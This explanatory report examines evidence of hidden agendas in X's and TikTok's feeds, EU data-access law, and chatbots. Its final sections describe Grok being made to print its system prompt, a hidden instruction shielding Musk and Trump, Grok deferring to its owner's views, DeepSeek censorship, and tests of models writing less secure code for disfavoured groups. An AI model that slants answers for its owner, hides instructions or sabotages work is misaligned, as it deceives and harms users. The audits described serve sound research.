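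The researchers measured how many more participants saw each of 2,667 accounts in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, then tested which account characteristics were associated with a gain. The accounts that gained most were those Musk had replied to or retweeted since buying Twitter. He had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as expected if politics had made no difference, and with 28 of the left-leaning ones, about half as many as expected. Accounts that stirred up conflict also gained. On average, 30% of a right-leaning account's tweets stirred up conflict, compared with 22% of a left-leaning account's. When the researchers adjusted for posting style, verification status and Musk's attention, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones.

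The researchers conclude that right-leaning accounts probably gained visibility because of their behaviour and Musk's attention, rather than their politics. But left-leaning accounts still lost visibility relative to neutral ones after the same adjustments, so a gap between left and right remained. The researchers also acknowledge that the study was not a randomised experiment. Musk may reply to accounts that are already becoming popular, in which case his attention would be more a result of their success than a cause of it.

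Adjusting for Musk's attention also removes an effect that an investigator of hidden agendas would want to keep. If the ranking promoted Musk and Musk promoted conservatives, the software would need no rule about political parties to favor conservatives. A statistical adjustment would then make the party effect disappear, even though the owner's preferences had shaped what millions of people saw. Musk's replies and retweets were public, but if Platformer is right, the multiplier that gave him such a large audience was hidden.

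### What the published code reveals

Twitter published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023, nearly seven weeks after the Super Bowl. Outsiders could now see that the system first gathered candidate posts from accounts the user followed and from other accounts with similar audiences. A neural network then predicted how likely the user was to engage with each post in each of ten ways, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on it for two minutes. Rules and filters then adjusted the results.

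The code also contained labels that recorded whether a user was a Democrat or a Republican and whether Musk had written a tweet. Efstratiou and colleagues think engineers probably used them for testing and monitoring. A company would need such labels to check its work whether it wanted to favour a party or avoid favouring one, so their presence proves only that Twitter could measure how a ranking change affected each party and Musk.

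Twitter withheld the trained network and its training data. Outsiders also could not confirm that the company was running the published code. Pixel Envy found that, as of late 2024, the public version had not changed since July 2023, so outsiders could not use it to check whether X had altered its ranking around the time of Musk's endorsement.

In January 2026 X published code for a rebuilt system. A model based on Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, now predicts how each user will react to a post, and X removed most of the hand-written rules. The release left out the trained model that X uses and the numbers that determine how much each predicted reaction counts. In some ways, reading this code is less informative than reading the 2023 version. Anyone with the full program could see a hand-written rule that favoured one account, but a learned preference is spread across the model's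 parameters, and only tests on the model itself could reveal it.

Published code can still support claims about design. Amnesty International (2025) analysed X's code and concluded that the platform's design made heated exchanges more likely, and that X had played a central role in spreading the false stories behind the racist riots in Britain in summer 2024. The code is reasonable evidence for the first conclusion, but an investigator would need X's records of who saw the false stories to establish how far the ranking spread them.

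### The French investigation

Prosecutors can demand records that researchers can only ask for. In January 2025, Paris prosecutors opened an investigation into X after a complaint from Éric Bothorel, a French member of parliament. X said he had accused it of manipulating its algorithm for "foreign interference", and called the accusation completely false. In July, prosecutors stepped up the case, which allowed police to carry out searches and wiretaps.

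The prosecutors asked X for its algorithm on 19 July. The Reuters report *X says it won’t cooperate with ‘politically motivated’ French probe*, published by ThePrint, gives both sides' accounts. X said that the prosecutors wanted its recommendation algorithm and real-time data about users' posts, and that it had a legal right to refuse. The prosecutors said they had asked only for the algorithm and had offered a secure channel for confidential access. If so, their request was too narrow to settle the matter, because measuring the algorithm's effect would also require data on what users posted and saw.

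X also objected to David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi, who it said would analyse the material, and accused both of "open hostility towards X". The two had worked together on the volunteer audit of Twitter's recommendations. Panahi said that he had no part in the investigation, that someone had mentioned his name by mistake, and that none of his research with Chavalarias had been hostile to X. Chavalarias did not answer Reuters' request for comment.

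X's complaint was stronger in Chavalarias's case, since he had publicly encouraged people to leave the platform. An expert who dislikes a company can still measure its feed correctly, but his dislike could affect which tests he chooses, so a court would have good reason to want someone else to repeat them. That is a reason to add a second expert or let X's engineers check the analysis, but it does not justify withholding the algorithm from every expert. X's refusal is only weak evidence of a hidden agenda, because a company with nothing to hide might also resist giving trade secrets to prosecutors who were treating it as a criminal suspect.

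On 3 February 2026 French police searched X's Paris offices with Europol present, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026), a profile of Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section. By then the case was expanding beyond X's feed, and it came to include suspected complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images, sexual deepfakes and the denial of crimes against humanity. In March Brousse also alerted the US Securities and Exchange Commission to possible market manipulation. The prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, but neither came.

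Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reported on 7 May that the Paris prosecutor had then opened a judicial investigation, which puts independent investigating judges in charge. The prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and its holding company under formal investigation. Judges can take that step when there is serious or consistent evidence against a suspect, and it does not necessarily lead to a trial.

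In *Cybercombattante*, a book due out on 2 September, Brousse repeated the call for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. X had already called the case political, and that claim is easier to believe when a prosecutor argues publicly for a suspect's formal investigation while judges are considering it. AFP's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026) reports that in October the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Musk of orchestrating online harassment of European leaders and warned of foreign interference in the 2027 presidential election. Musk does post about European politics to more than 240 million followers, but he does so openly, and his posts are not evidence of how X ranks other users' posts.

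By early December 2026 no court had found that X manipulated its algorithm, and there was no public sign that the judges had placed Musk under formal investigation. The judges are better equipped to establish intent than any of the researchers, because they can seize messages and question the people who wrote the code. But the case now covers so many other suspected offences that it could end in convictions without a ruling on Bothorel's original accusation.

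## Europe's legal right to platform data

Twitter and Meta voluntarily let researchers study their feeds, but X under Elon Musk largely did not. The European Union has tried to make access mandatory for the biggest platforms. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, gives researchers a right to these platforms' data, including data that the public cannot see.

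### Why voluntary access failed

Researchers at New York University set up the Ad Observatory in 2020. They asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them, so that the researchers could look for ads missing from Facebook's public archive. In August 2021 Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that autumn, disabled the researchers' accounts. It said the extension broke its rules on collecting data, and that a privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission obliged it to enforce them. An official at the commission replied that the settlement allowed Facebook to make exceptions for research in the public interest.

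In August 2024 Meta also closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics had used to track which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Twitter had once given academics up to ten million tweets a month for free, but ended that programme under Musk. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the $5,000 version of the company's paid service covered only a tenth as many tweets.

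A company may have honest reasons for such decisions, including its users' privacy and the cost of running a free service. But in each case, the company being studied also decided whether the research could continue.

### Two routes to the data

Article 40 applies only to services that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as very large online platforms or search engines. Each of these services has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two routes to their data.

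| | Paragraph 12 | Paragraph 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What anyone can see on the service | Non-public data |
| Who may apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests, with or without a university post | "Vetted researchers", who must also belong to a research institution and publish their results free of charge |
| Who decides | The platform, under the Commission's supervision | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
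| In effect since | 2023 | 29 October 2025 |

On either route, the research must help explain "systemic risks" in the EU. The law lists negative effects on elections and public debate among these risks, so researchers could ask for data to find out whether a feed favours one party.

Paragraph 4 was already in the DSA, but researchers could not use it until the Commission wrote detailed rules, known as a delegated act. When these took effect on 29 October 2025, researchers gained an online portal for applications and a timetable for decisions. Platforms should now publish catalogues of the data they hold. The catalogues need not be complete, and researchers may request data they don't list.

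### One application from start to finish

A Dutch team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Two of its members, Goanta and Iamnitchi, describe what happened in the blog post *If at first you don't succeed*. The team wanted to study paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Hidden payments to influencers and money from live streams appeared to have given some candidates an unfair boost on TikTok.

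The team asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool did not reliably deliver. It also asked for non-public material, including user-reported posts and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

The researchers sent the application to the Dutch regulator, as the rules allow. TikTok has its EU base in Ireland, so the Dutch regulator could only give an opinion, and the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had to make the decision. The rules give the deciding regulator 80 working days to approve an application or explain why it cannot. Coimisiún na Meán rejected this one on 19 February 2026.

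The application failed on five of seven criteria. The regulator found that the applicants had not:

- proved that they qualified as vetted researchers;
- said enough about their independence from commercial interests;
- shown that they could keep the data secure and confidential;
- justified the data and the periods they asked for;
- explained what they would publish and how they would protect personal data when they did.

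If the application had succeeded, the regulator would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request" specifying the data and how the researchers should receive it. TikTok could then have asked for changes or proposed mediation, but the regulator would have made the final decision.

Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blamed themselves. They had treated the application like a research grant proposal, when it was a legal procedure whose outcome a platform could challenge in court. They failed to prove that they worked at universities because they had sent documents in the wrong language. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start. They also regret applying before the regulators had published guidance, since a weak application takes up space in a queue handled mainly in Ireland, where most of the big platforms are based.

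Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work, but their request still failed on five points. A newcomer without legal help would probably do no better. The rejection isn't evidence about TikTok either way, because the company never had to respond to the request.

By 19 May 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications for vetted access, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. The Commission and the regulators met the platforms that day to prepare for the first requests, and the platforms promised to cooperate. Researchers therefore had little or no data more than six months after vetted access began.

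### What platforms may object to

*Seeing in the dark* (Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale, 2026) explains that a platform can ask the regulator to amend a reasoned request for data if it does not have the data, or if providing it could endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. The platform must then propose another way to provide the data, or suggest other data that would serve the purpose. The regulator has 15 days to decide.

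Commercial interests alone cannot justify a refusal, but they can affect how researchers get access. The regulator might, for instance, let them analyse the data inside a secure system but not take a copy away.

The regulator should already have checked the applicants' safeguards by this stage, so users' privacy is not a separate ground for objecting. Concern about privacy is still reasonable. An academic's quiz app collected the details of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never used the app, and the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used that data for political campaigns. A person's full TikTok viewing history could be just as revealing.

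Platforms also have reason to fear that careless publication could reveal which signals lift a post in the ranking, helping spammers and propagandists manipulate it. Secure access deals with much of this risk, but Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that researchers may have to agree not to share the data with anyone outside their team, which would make it hard for others to check the results. If the researchers found that a feed favours one party, outsiders would have to trust them, much as they had to trust Twitter's figures on amplification.

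### Whether the law reaches a hidden agenda

Vetted access could greatly help researchers isolate an algorithm's effect. Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reports that researchers can request data on how recommendations and algorithms operate. Records of what a feed showed, to whom and for how long would fill the largest gap in the audits of TikTok and X, where auditors had to guess at watch time and at what people had uploaded.

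The delegated act's preamble also mentions the results of A/B tests, in which a platform tries out a feature on randomly chosen users. Researchers might therefore be able to obtain data from a holdout group like Twitter's. They probably couldn't require a new experiment, because Article 40 gives access to data, and a platform could truthfully reply that it has none from a test it never ran. Researchers who wanted to vary the weight of a "like" and measure the effect on each party's reach would still need the company's consent.

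Past records have one advantage over a new experiment because a company cannot temporarily improve a feed that people saw last year, though it could still hand over incomplete records. Platforms should supply documentation with the data, including logs of changes. A good log might have alerted readers to Meta's emergency measures in 2020.

Botero Arcila and colleagues see a deeper problem in the rule that data must be "necessary" and "proportionate" to the research, because someone who has never seen inside a platform can hardly say in advance which data are necessary. Meta's academic partners had also struggled to know what to ask for. Botero Arcila and colleagues argue that regulators should interpret the rule broadly and allow access to system-level data, which describe how a whole platform behaved over a period. A sample chosen by keyword contains only what the researcher already thought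 to look for.

The law helps auditors least with evidence of intent. The closest attempt to get it was the Dutch team's request for TikTok's internal guidelines. Leaked guidelines of that kind had been the best evidence that TikTok once censored subjects sensitive in China. But the team failed on other points, so its case did not settle whether Article 40 covers such documents. Executives' emails look even harder to obtain. They are not clearly "data" under the law, and researchers cannot show that an email is necessary to a study without knowing that it exists. Source code would be easier to specify in a request, but it is also where a platform's claim of trade secrecy would be strongest.

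The right also applies only to research on risks in the EU, so a study purely about whether TikTok helped Trump would not qualify. Gmail's filter is excluded altogether because private email is not an online platform under the DSA.

### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Of that, €40 million was for X's treatment of researchers who wanted public data. The rest was for its paid blue checkmarks, which the Commission considered deceptive, and for its archive of advertisements. The Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives released the Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) in January 2026, and the Commission published it in May (MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026)).

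For five months after paragraph 12 took effect, X had no set process for assessing applications and approved none. By May 2024 it had accepted 4.7% of applications, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026). X told the Commission about only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time. It sometimes asked an applicant for more details on one point and then rejected the application on another.

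X argued that the law covered only research that was directly and exclusively about risks in the EU, and about how X's systems work rather than how people misuse them. It also turned away researchers outside the EU, citing data protection. The Commission replied that a study of elections worldwide can help explain threats to European ones, and that X itself had to ensure that any transfer of data abroad complied with privacy law.

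The Commission also objected to X's ban on scraping, the automated copying of public pages. Fabbri notes that the decision treats scraping as necessary for research on X's recommendation system. Most independent audits of a platform's feed depend on scraping, so a company that can forbid it can prevent them.

The Commission's investigation of the ad archive used much the same method as the Ad Observatory. A Paris institute had found that the archive contained only 58% of the ads that a sample of French users saw in 2023 and 2024, and the Commission's own research supported the result. The second check was useful because X disputed the impartiality of the institute's director, David Chavalarias, in the French case.

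The archive also made users wait 3 minutes and 20 seconds for every report, including empty ones. The Commission found that the page always checked for updates 100 times, two seconds apart, before delivering the file. Outsiders could tell from this behaviour alone that somebody had programmed a delay, but not whether the programmer wanted to discourage researchers or had carelessly left in a default setting.

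None of this is a finding that X's ranking favours a party or its owner. X also had a commercial motive for obstructing researchers, since it sold the same data. Marsh and Seiling point out that approved researchers received data anyone could buy for $5,000 a month, which weakens the House committee's claim that the Commission sought X's "coveted" internal data.

### X's plan and its appeal

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. X promised eligible researchers free access and faster decisions, and agreed to stop forbidding them to scrape public data. It has six months to carry this out, followed by an outside audit, so nobody will be able to judge the plan properly before 2027. The national regulators' joint board had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit, according to the European Commission's *Commission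 accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission clarified several points before accepting it despite the board's opinion.

Musk, X and its parent company xAI Holdings each appealed against the fine to the EU's General Court on 16 February (Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*). ADF International, a campaign group supporting X, calls the DSA a censorship law in its press release *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026). That criticism does not apply well to the part of the case about researchers, since giving them access to public posts does not remove any posts.

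In August the US government asked the court for permission to support X (Crofts 2026, *US government seeks to back X in Digital Services Act appeal*). Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* then reported that the government had announced it would join the effort to overturn the fine. Members of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose work depends on platform data, asked to intervene on the Commission's side. If X wins the part of the case about researchers' access to data, other platforms could return to the narrow reading that the Commission rejected.

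### What the regulator could see at TikTok

Researchers have to apply for data, but the DSA lets the Commission demand information, inspect a company's premises and order access to databases and algorithms. The Commission used some of these powers to investigate TikTok's "For You" feed, and announced preliminary findings on 6 November 2026.

The Commission accused TikTok of drawing users into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Its investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm came from repetition. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that the investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They concluded that refreshing the feed helped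 only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

Outsiders had much less information. TikTok's published annual risk report says the company spreads out videos on themes that may become harmful through repetition. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the report does not specify how much repetition TikTok allows. TikTok rates the remaining risk as "Medium", partly based on how many rule-breaking videos it removes, but that number cannot show whether the feed keeps serving permitted videos on the same theme.

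TikTok rejected the Commission's findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Outsiders cannot check the Commission's tests, because it keeps its methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them. Researchers with dummy accounts could at least test the claims about the refresh and "not interested" buttons.

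One official told journalists that the investigators had not needed "the exact algorithm". That is plausible because this accusation concerns what the feed does and whether TikTok took the risk seriously. The Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone at TikTok wanted to make users unhappy. It could act against a politically skewed feed in the same way, by showing that the platform had failed to assess and reduce a risk to elections. A regulator might therefore get a skew corrected without finding out whether anyone had intended it.

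### Whether chatbots are covered

Article 40 applies to a chatbot only if the Commission has designated the service, no matter how many people use it. A chatbot that answers one person privately is not much like a platform, which spreads users' posts to the public, but one that searches the web is more like a search engine. A chatbot built into a designated service may also fall under that service's duties, and the applications about "AI features" suggest that some researchers hope it does. But Article 40 was designed for data about platforms, and even where it applies, auditors who want to inspect a language model's internal workings still depend mostly on its developer's consent.

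## Chatbots accused of serving their owners or governments

Chatbot auditors mostly have no legal right to a company's data, but they can ask a chatbot the same question a hundred times, then change one word and ask again. Users can also sometimes get a chatbot to print its system prompt. People have used both methods on xAI's Grok, which critics accuse of serving the company's owner, Elon Musk. They have also tested the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that critics accuse of serving the Chinese state.

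### The instruction to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump

In February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, an X user asked it who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print all the instructions it was following. eWeek reports that these included one to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat reports that a user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the instruction and got Grok to briefly disobey it and criticise both men.

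Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed that the line was real. His confirmation mattered because chatbots make things up, and Grok could have invented the prompt it printed. He said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and that "Elon was not involved at any point" (Latin Times). He also said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture (Fortune (2025)). xAI removed the line after users complained.

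The wording of the instruction is strong evidence of someone's intent, because a sentence that names the two people it protects is not a side effect of engagement or training data. But the wording doesn't show whether an employee wrote it hoping to please Musk or on his orders, and outsiders had only Babuschkin's word for which it was. Babuschkin also said xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them. This supports his account, since a visible prompt would be a poor place to hide an order from the owner.

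### The "white genocide" replies

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked it about other subjects. Musk, who grew up there, had promoted the false claim that white South Africans were victims of a genocide. Users noticed the replies because they were so out of place. Some asked Grok to explain itself, and it answered that it had been instructed to accept the claim as real. This answer was weak evidence, because a chatbot asked to explain its behaviour may give a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

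xAI then announced that somebody had changed the prompt of the bot that replies to posts on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke company policy, according to the statement reproduced by IT-Online. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI put the change in the early hours of that day and called it unauthorised, as it had in February.

xAI named nobody and did not publish the offending words, so outsiders knew less than they had in February. However, the replies had started abruptly and turned up under unrelated questions, which fits a new instruction much better than it fits a slow drift in training. With the company's admission as well, there is little doubt about the cause.

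Intent is harder to establish. Both unauthorised changes suited Musk, one by protecting his reputation and the other by repeating his opinion. If staff were merely careless, some of their edits should have gone against him, although such edits might have attracted less attention. But Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that Grok had often contradicted Musk, including on immigration and transgender issues, which suggests that xAI either had not tried to make it a mouthpiece for him or had largely failed.

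### The searches for Musk's opinions

In July 2025 users of the new Grok 4 noticed that it looked up Musk's views before giving its own. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked it about Israel and the Palestinians and found that 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Other users saw the same thing when they asked about abortion and US immigration (The Decoder, 2025).

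In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes buying a subscription and reproducing the behaviour at his first attempt. He asked Grok to say in one word which side it supported. Grok displayed a summary of its reasoning and a list of its searches, including one for posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. It then answered "Israel".

A model's written reasoning can leave out part of how it reached an answer, but Grok actually ran the search, so Willison had better evidence than the users who had asked Grok to explain itself in May.

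Willison next checked whether Grok had been given an instruction to search for Musk's views. Grok readily printed its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt did include an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Another user had found that the wording of the question mattered, so Willison replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support". Grok then ran five searches and produced a long comparison of both sides' arguments. Someone else reported a run in which Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and chose "Palestine".

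Willison guessed that the model had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so used Musk's opinions as a guide to its own. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this. Four days later xAI gave much the same explanation, saying that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion and searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

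The results fit that explanation better than a hidden instruction to promote Musk's politics. Such an instruction should also have affected the answer to "who should one support", since that answer could persuade a reader just as easily. But outsiders could not see whether xAI's training had rewarded the model for agreeing with the company or its owner.

### What a published prompt leaves out

After the May episode, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and invited the public to comment on every change. This is useful because a prompt takes effect at once and anyone can read it. If a prompt contains an instruction to favour someone, auditors can read it there without running dummy accounts for months or arguing about statistics. The owner can also delete the instruction and show that the behaviour stops.

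A prompt with no suspicious instructions is much weaker evidence of innocence. As with X's ranking code, outsiders cannot confirm that xAI is running the text it has published. They can ask Grok to print its prompt and compare the two, but a company that wanted to deceive them could tell the model to recite the public version. A chatbot may also receive instructions in several places. According to Walls, the February line was in the part of the prompt that came with search results, so someone who had read only the main prompt would have missed it.

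The prompt also doesn't show what the model learned in training. Grok's searches for Musk's views came from the trained model, and nothing in the July prompt indicated them. The new line did not remove every sign of favouritism either. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) reports that in November of that year Grok insisted that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus. Musk said users had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts.

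### DeepSeek's answers about China

DeepSeek lets anyone download its models' weights, so outsiders can run a model on their own computers, without the company's system prompt or any filters in its app, and test what it learned in training.

China's rules for generative AI require services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine national unity. A Chinese company that trains its chatbot to avoid the subject of Tiananmen Square is obeying a published law. However, users often can't tell how the law affects a particular answer. A user in Ohio who asks about Taiwan and receives Beijing's position as plain fact isn't told that the law had anything to do with it. A concealed aim would go beyond what the law openly demands, for example by sabotaging the work of people the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) dislikes.

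The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested DeepSeek's models for censorship in September 2025 as part of a broader evaluation. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. This part of the evaluation used 190 open-ended questions in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

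CAISI answers to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to look at tests by other groups, which found a difference in the same direction. A 2026 study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* put 145 politically sensitive questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused to answer 30% to 60% of the time and the Western ones at most 3%, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

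*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far a model's answers depart from those of other models. DeepSeek-R1 departed from the rest in all ten categories on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, but not on 100 questions about sensitive American subjects. The American questions provide a control that CAISI's comparison lacked, because a model that was simply bad at politics would have stood out on both sets.

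The same test found no departure on the Chinese questions when Amazon's cloud service hosted R1. If Amazon was running the same weights, the difference must have come from something outside them, such as a prompt, a filter or a setting. But other evidence indicates that some of the censorship is in the weights. CrowdStrike, an American security company, ran the raw model and asked it to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. R1 refused 45% of the time. CrowdStrike used the term "intrinsic kill switch" for cases in which R1 planned the task in detail while reasoning, then replied only that it could not help.

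Besides refusing to answer some questions, DeepSeek has inserted praise for China into an answer. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, describes an Estonian assessment in which DeepSeek answered a question about Russian atrocities at Bucha, Ukraine, with vague references to international concern, then added, unprompted, that China had consistently supported peace. An added sentence like this is harder for users to notice than a refusal because it looks like part of the answer.

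### Whether DeepSeek writes worse code for Beijing's enemies

CrowdStrike's main experiment tested for something closer to sabotage. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the company's researchers gave R1 and several other models 50 coding tasks. They kept the tasks the same and varied one line of the system prompt, telling the model, for instance, that it was coding for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. With 121 versions of that line and five attempts at each task with each version, every model received 30,250 prompts.

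R1's code contained serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the prompt had no added words. This rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points. Mentioning Falun Gong or the Uyghurs also made the code significantly less secure.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. CrowdStrike ran fifty tasks five times each, so 27.2% means 68 insecure responses out of 250, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. If the responses were independent, chance would produce an excess that large in roughly one of every 70 comparisons. CrowdStrike tried 120 variations on the baseline, so chance alone should have produced one or two such results. Uren suspected that the company had picked its most striking number. That several politically related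 words had an effect is better evidence than the size of any single result, but CrowdStrike did not publish figures for all of them.

Another language model judged whether the code was secure, and it agreed with a human expert on 91% of a sample of 85 responses. Random errors by the judge would have blurred the differences between prompts. Its errors could have created a difference only if words like "Tibet" also affected its judgments when they appeared in the code.

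CrowdStrike itself thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour changes its behaviour elsewhere. A model that had learned to associate the Uyghurs with something bad might do worse work whenever the word appeared. Figures that CrowdStrike released in September 2025 fit this explanation. According to Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, the code was unsafe 42.1% of the time when the customer was the Islamic State. Most of the world detests the Islamic State, so a model that did worse work for any group it had learned to associate with evil would produce this result even if nobody had trained it to target Beijing's enemies.

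A researcher on MATS, an AI safety training programme, tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result and failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, posted on the forum LessWrong under the name gersonkroiz, reports no clear effect across several versions of the tasks and of the judge's instructions, even when the prompt described the customer as promoting Falun Gong's ideology. But in one version the judge rated 85% of R1's code as vulnerable before any political words were added, so the rate could rise by less than a fifth, too little to show an effect as large as CrowdStrike's. The researcher also lacked a security background and many details of the original design. The failure lowers confidence in CrowdStrike's result but does not refute it.

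### Tests of newer Chinese models

In May 2026 Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, ran a similar test on four newer Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports how much each model's vulnerability score changed when the prompt mentioned a US government agency.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% |
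| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% |

All four Chinese companies work under the same law, but their models' results varied, and DeepSeek's newest model hardly reacted. This variation is evidence against a common order to sabotage American code. Booz Allen says it has no proof that anybody introduced the flaws on purpose, but it still wants the US government to ban the models. It also promotes its own expertise in evaluating foreign AI.

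The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* gives more reason for caution. Only 1,016 of 3,389 runs produced code that the company could score, or about 200 per model across dozens of prompts. One of MiniMax's worst results came from a request for missile software. The model's reasoning cited a rule against helping with military systems and went back and forth before the model wrote poor code. Many developers give their models a rule like that, and it may have nothing to do with China.

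Booz Allen's best idea was to pair requests about China with identical ones about Russia. If a model helps an American agency track Russian ships but not Chinese ones, a general refusal to do military work can't explain the difference. According to the appendix, the Chinese models refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one "in all cases". That cannot be right, because the company's chart shows average refusal rates for these models between 8% and 80%. Two of the Chinese requests, for a whistleblower app and a messaging service for Uyghurs abroad, also had no Russian version.

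Fox News asked two outside experts about the study, and they disagreed. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said the evidence did not support its claims about cause, and that real officials would not write such prompts. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that the developers had planted these triggers. He expected the difference in security to be small in practice. He also noted that coding tools increasingly give models whole files, which may contain an agency's name even if the user never typed it. Booz Allen had used the Chinese models online rather than on its own machines, so a provider's filters could have affected its results.

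Censorship in the newer models depends heavily on language. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found in late 2025 that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and 7% in English. A plan to influence foreigners would presumably target English, so the gap is better explained by compliance with domestic rules or by Chinese training text full of state media. Some of the censorship is also shallow. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model, trained on the first one's output, acknowledged the camps.

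### What tests of political slant can show

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their own chatbots' political balance in late 2025. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One of its models graded the answers for faults such as expressing a personal opinion or covering only one side. OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. Outsiders could not check this estimate because only OpenAI has the conversations.

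Anthropic tested chatbots for political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic policy and another for an essay defending the Republican alternative. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, Grok 4 scored 96% and GPT-5 scored 89%. Anthropic designed the test and supplied the judge, so it could easily have biased the results in its own favor, but it published its method and its model did not score highest.

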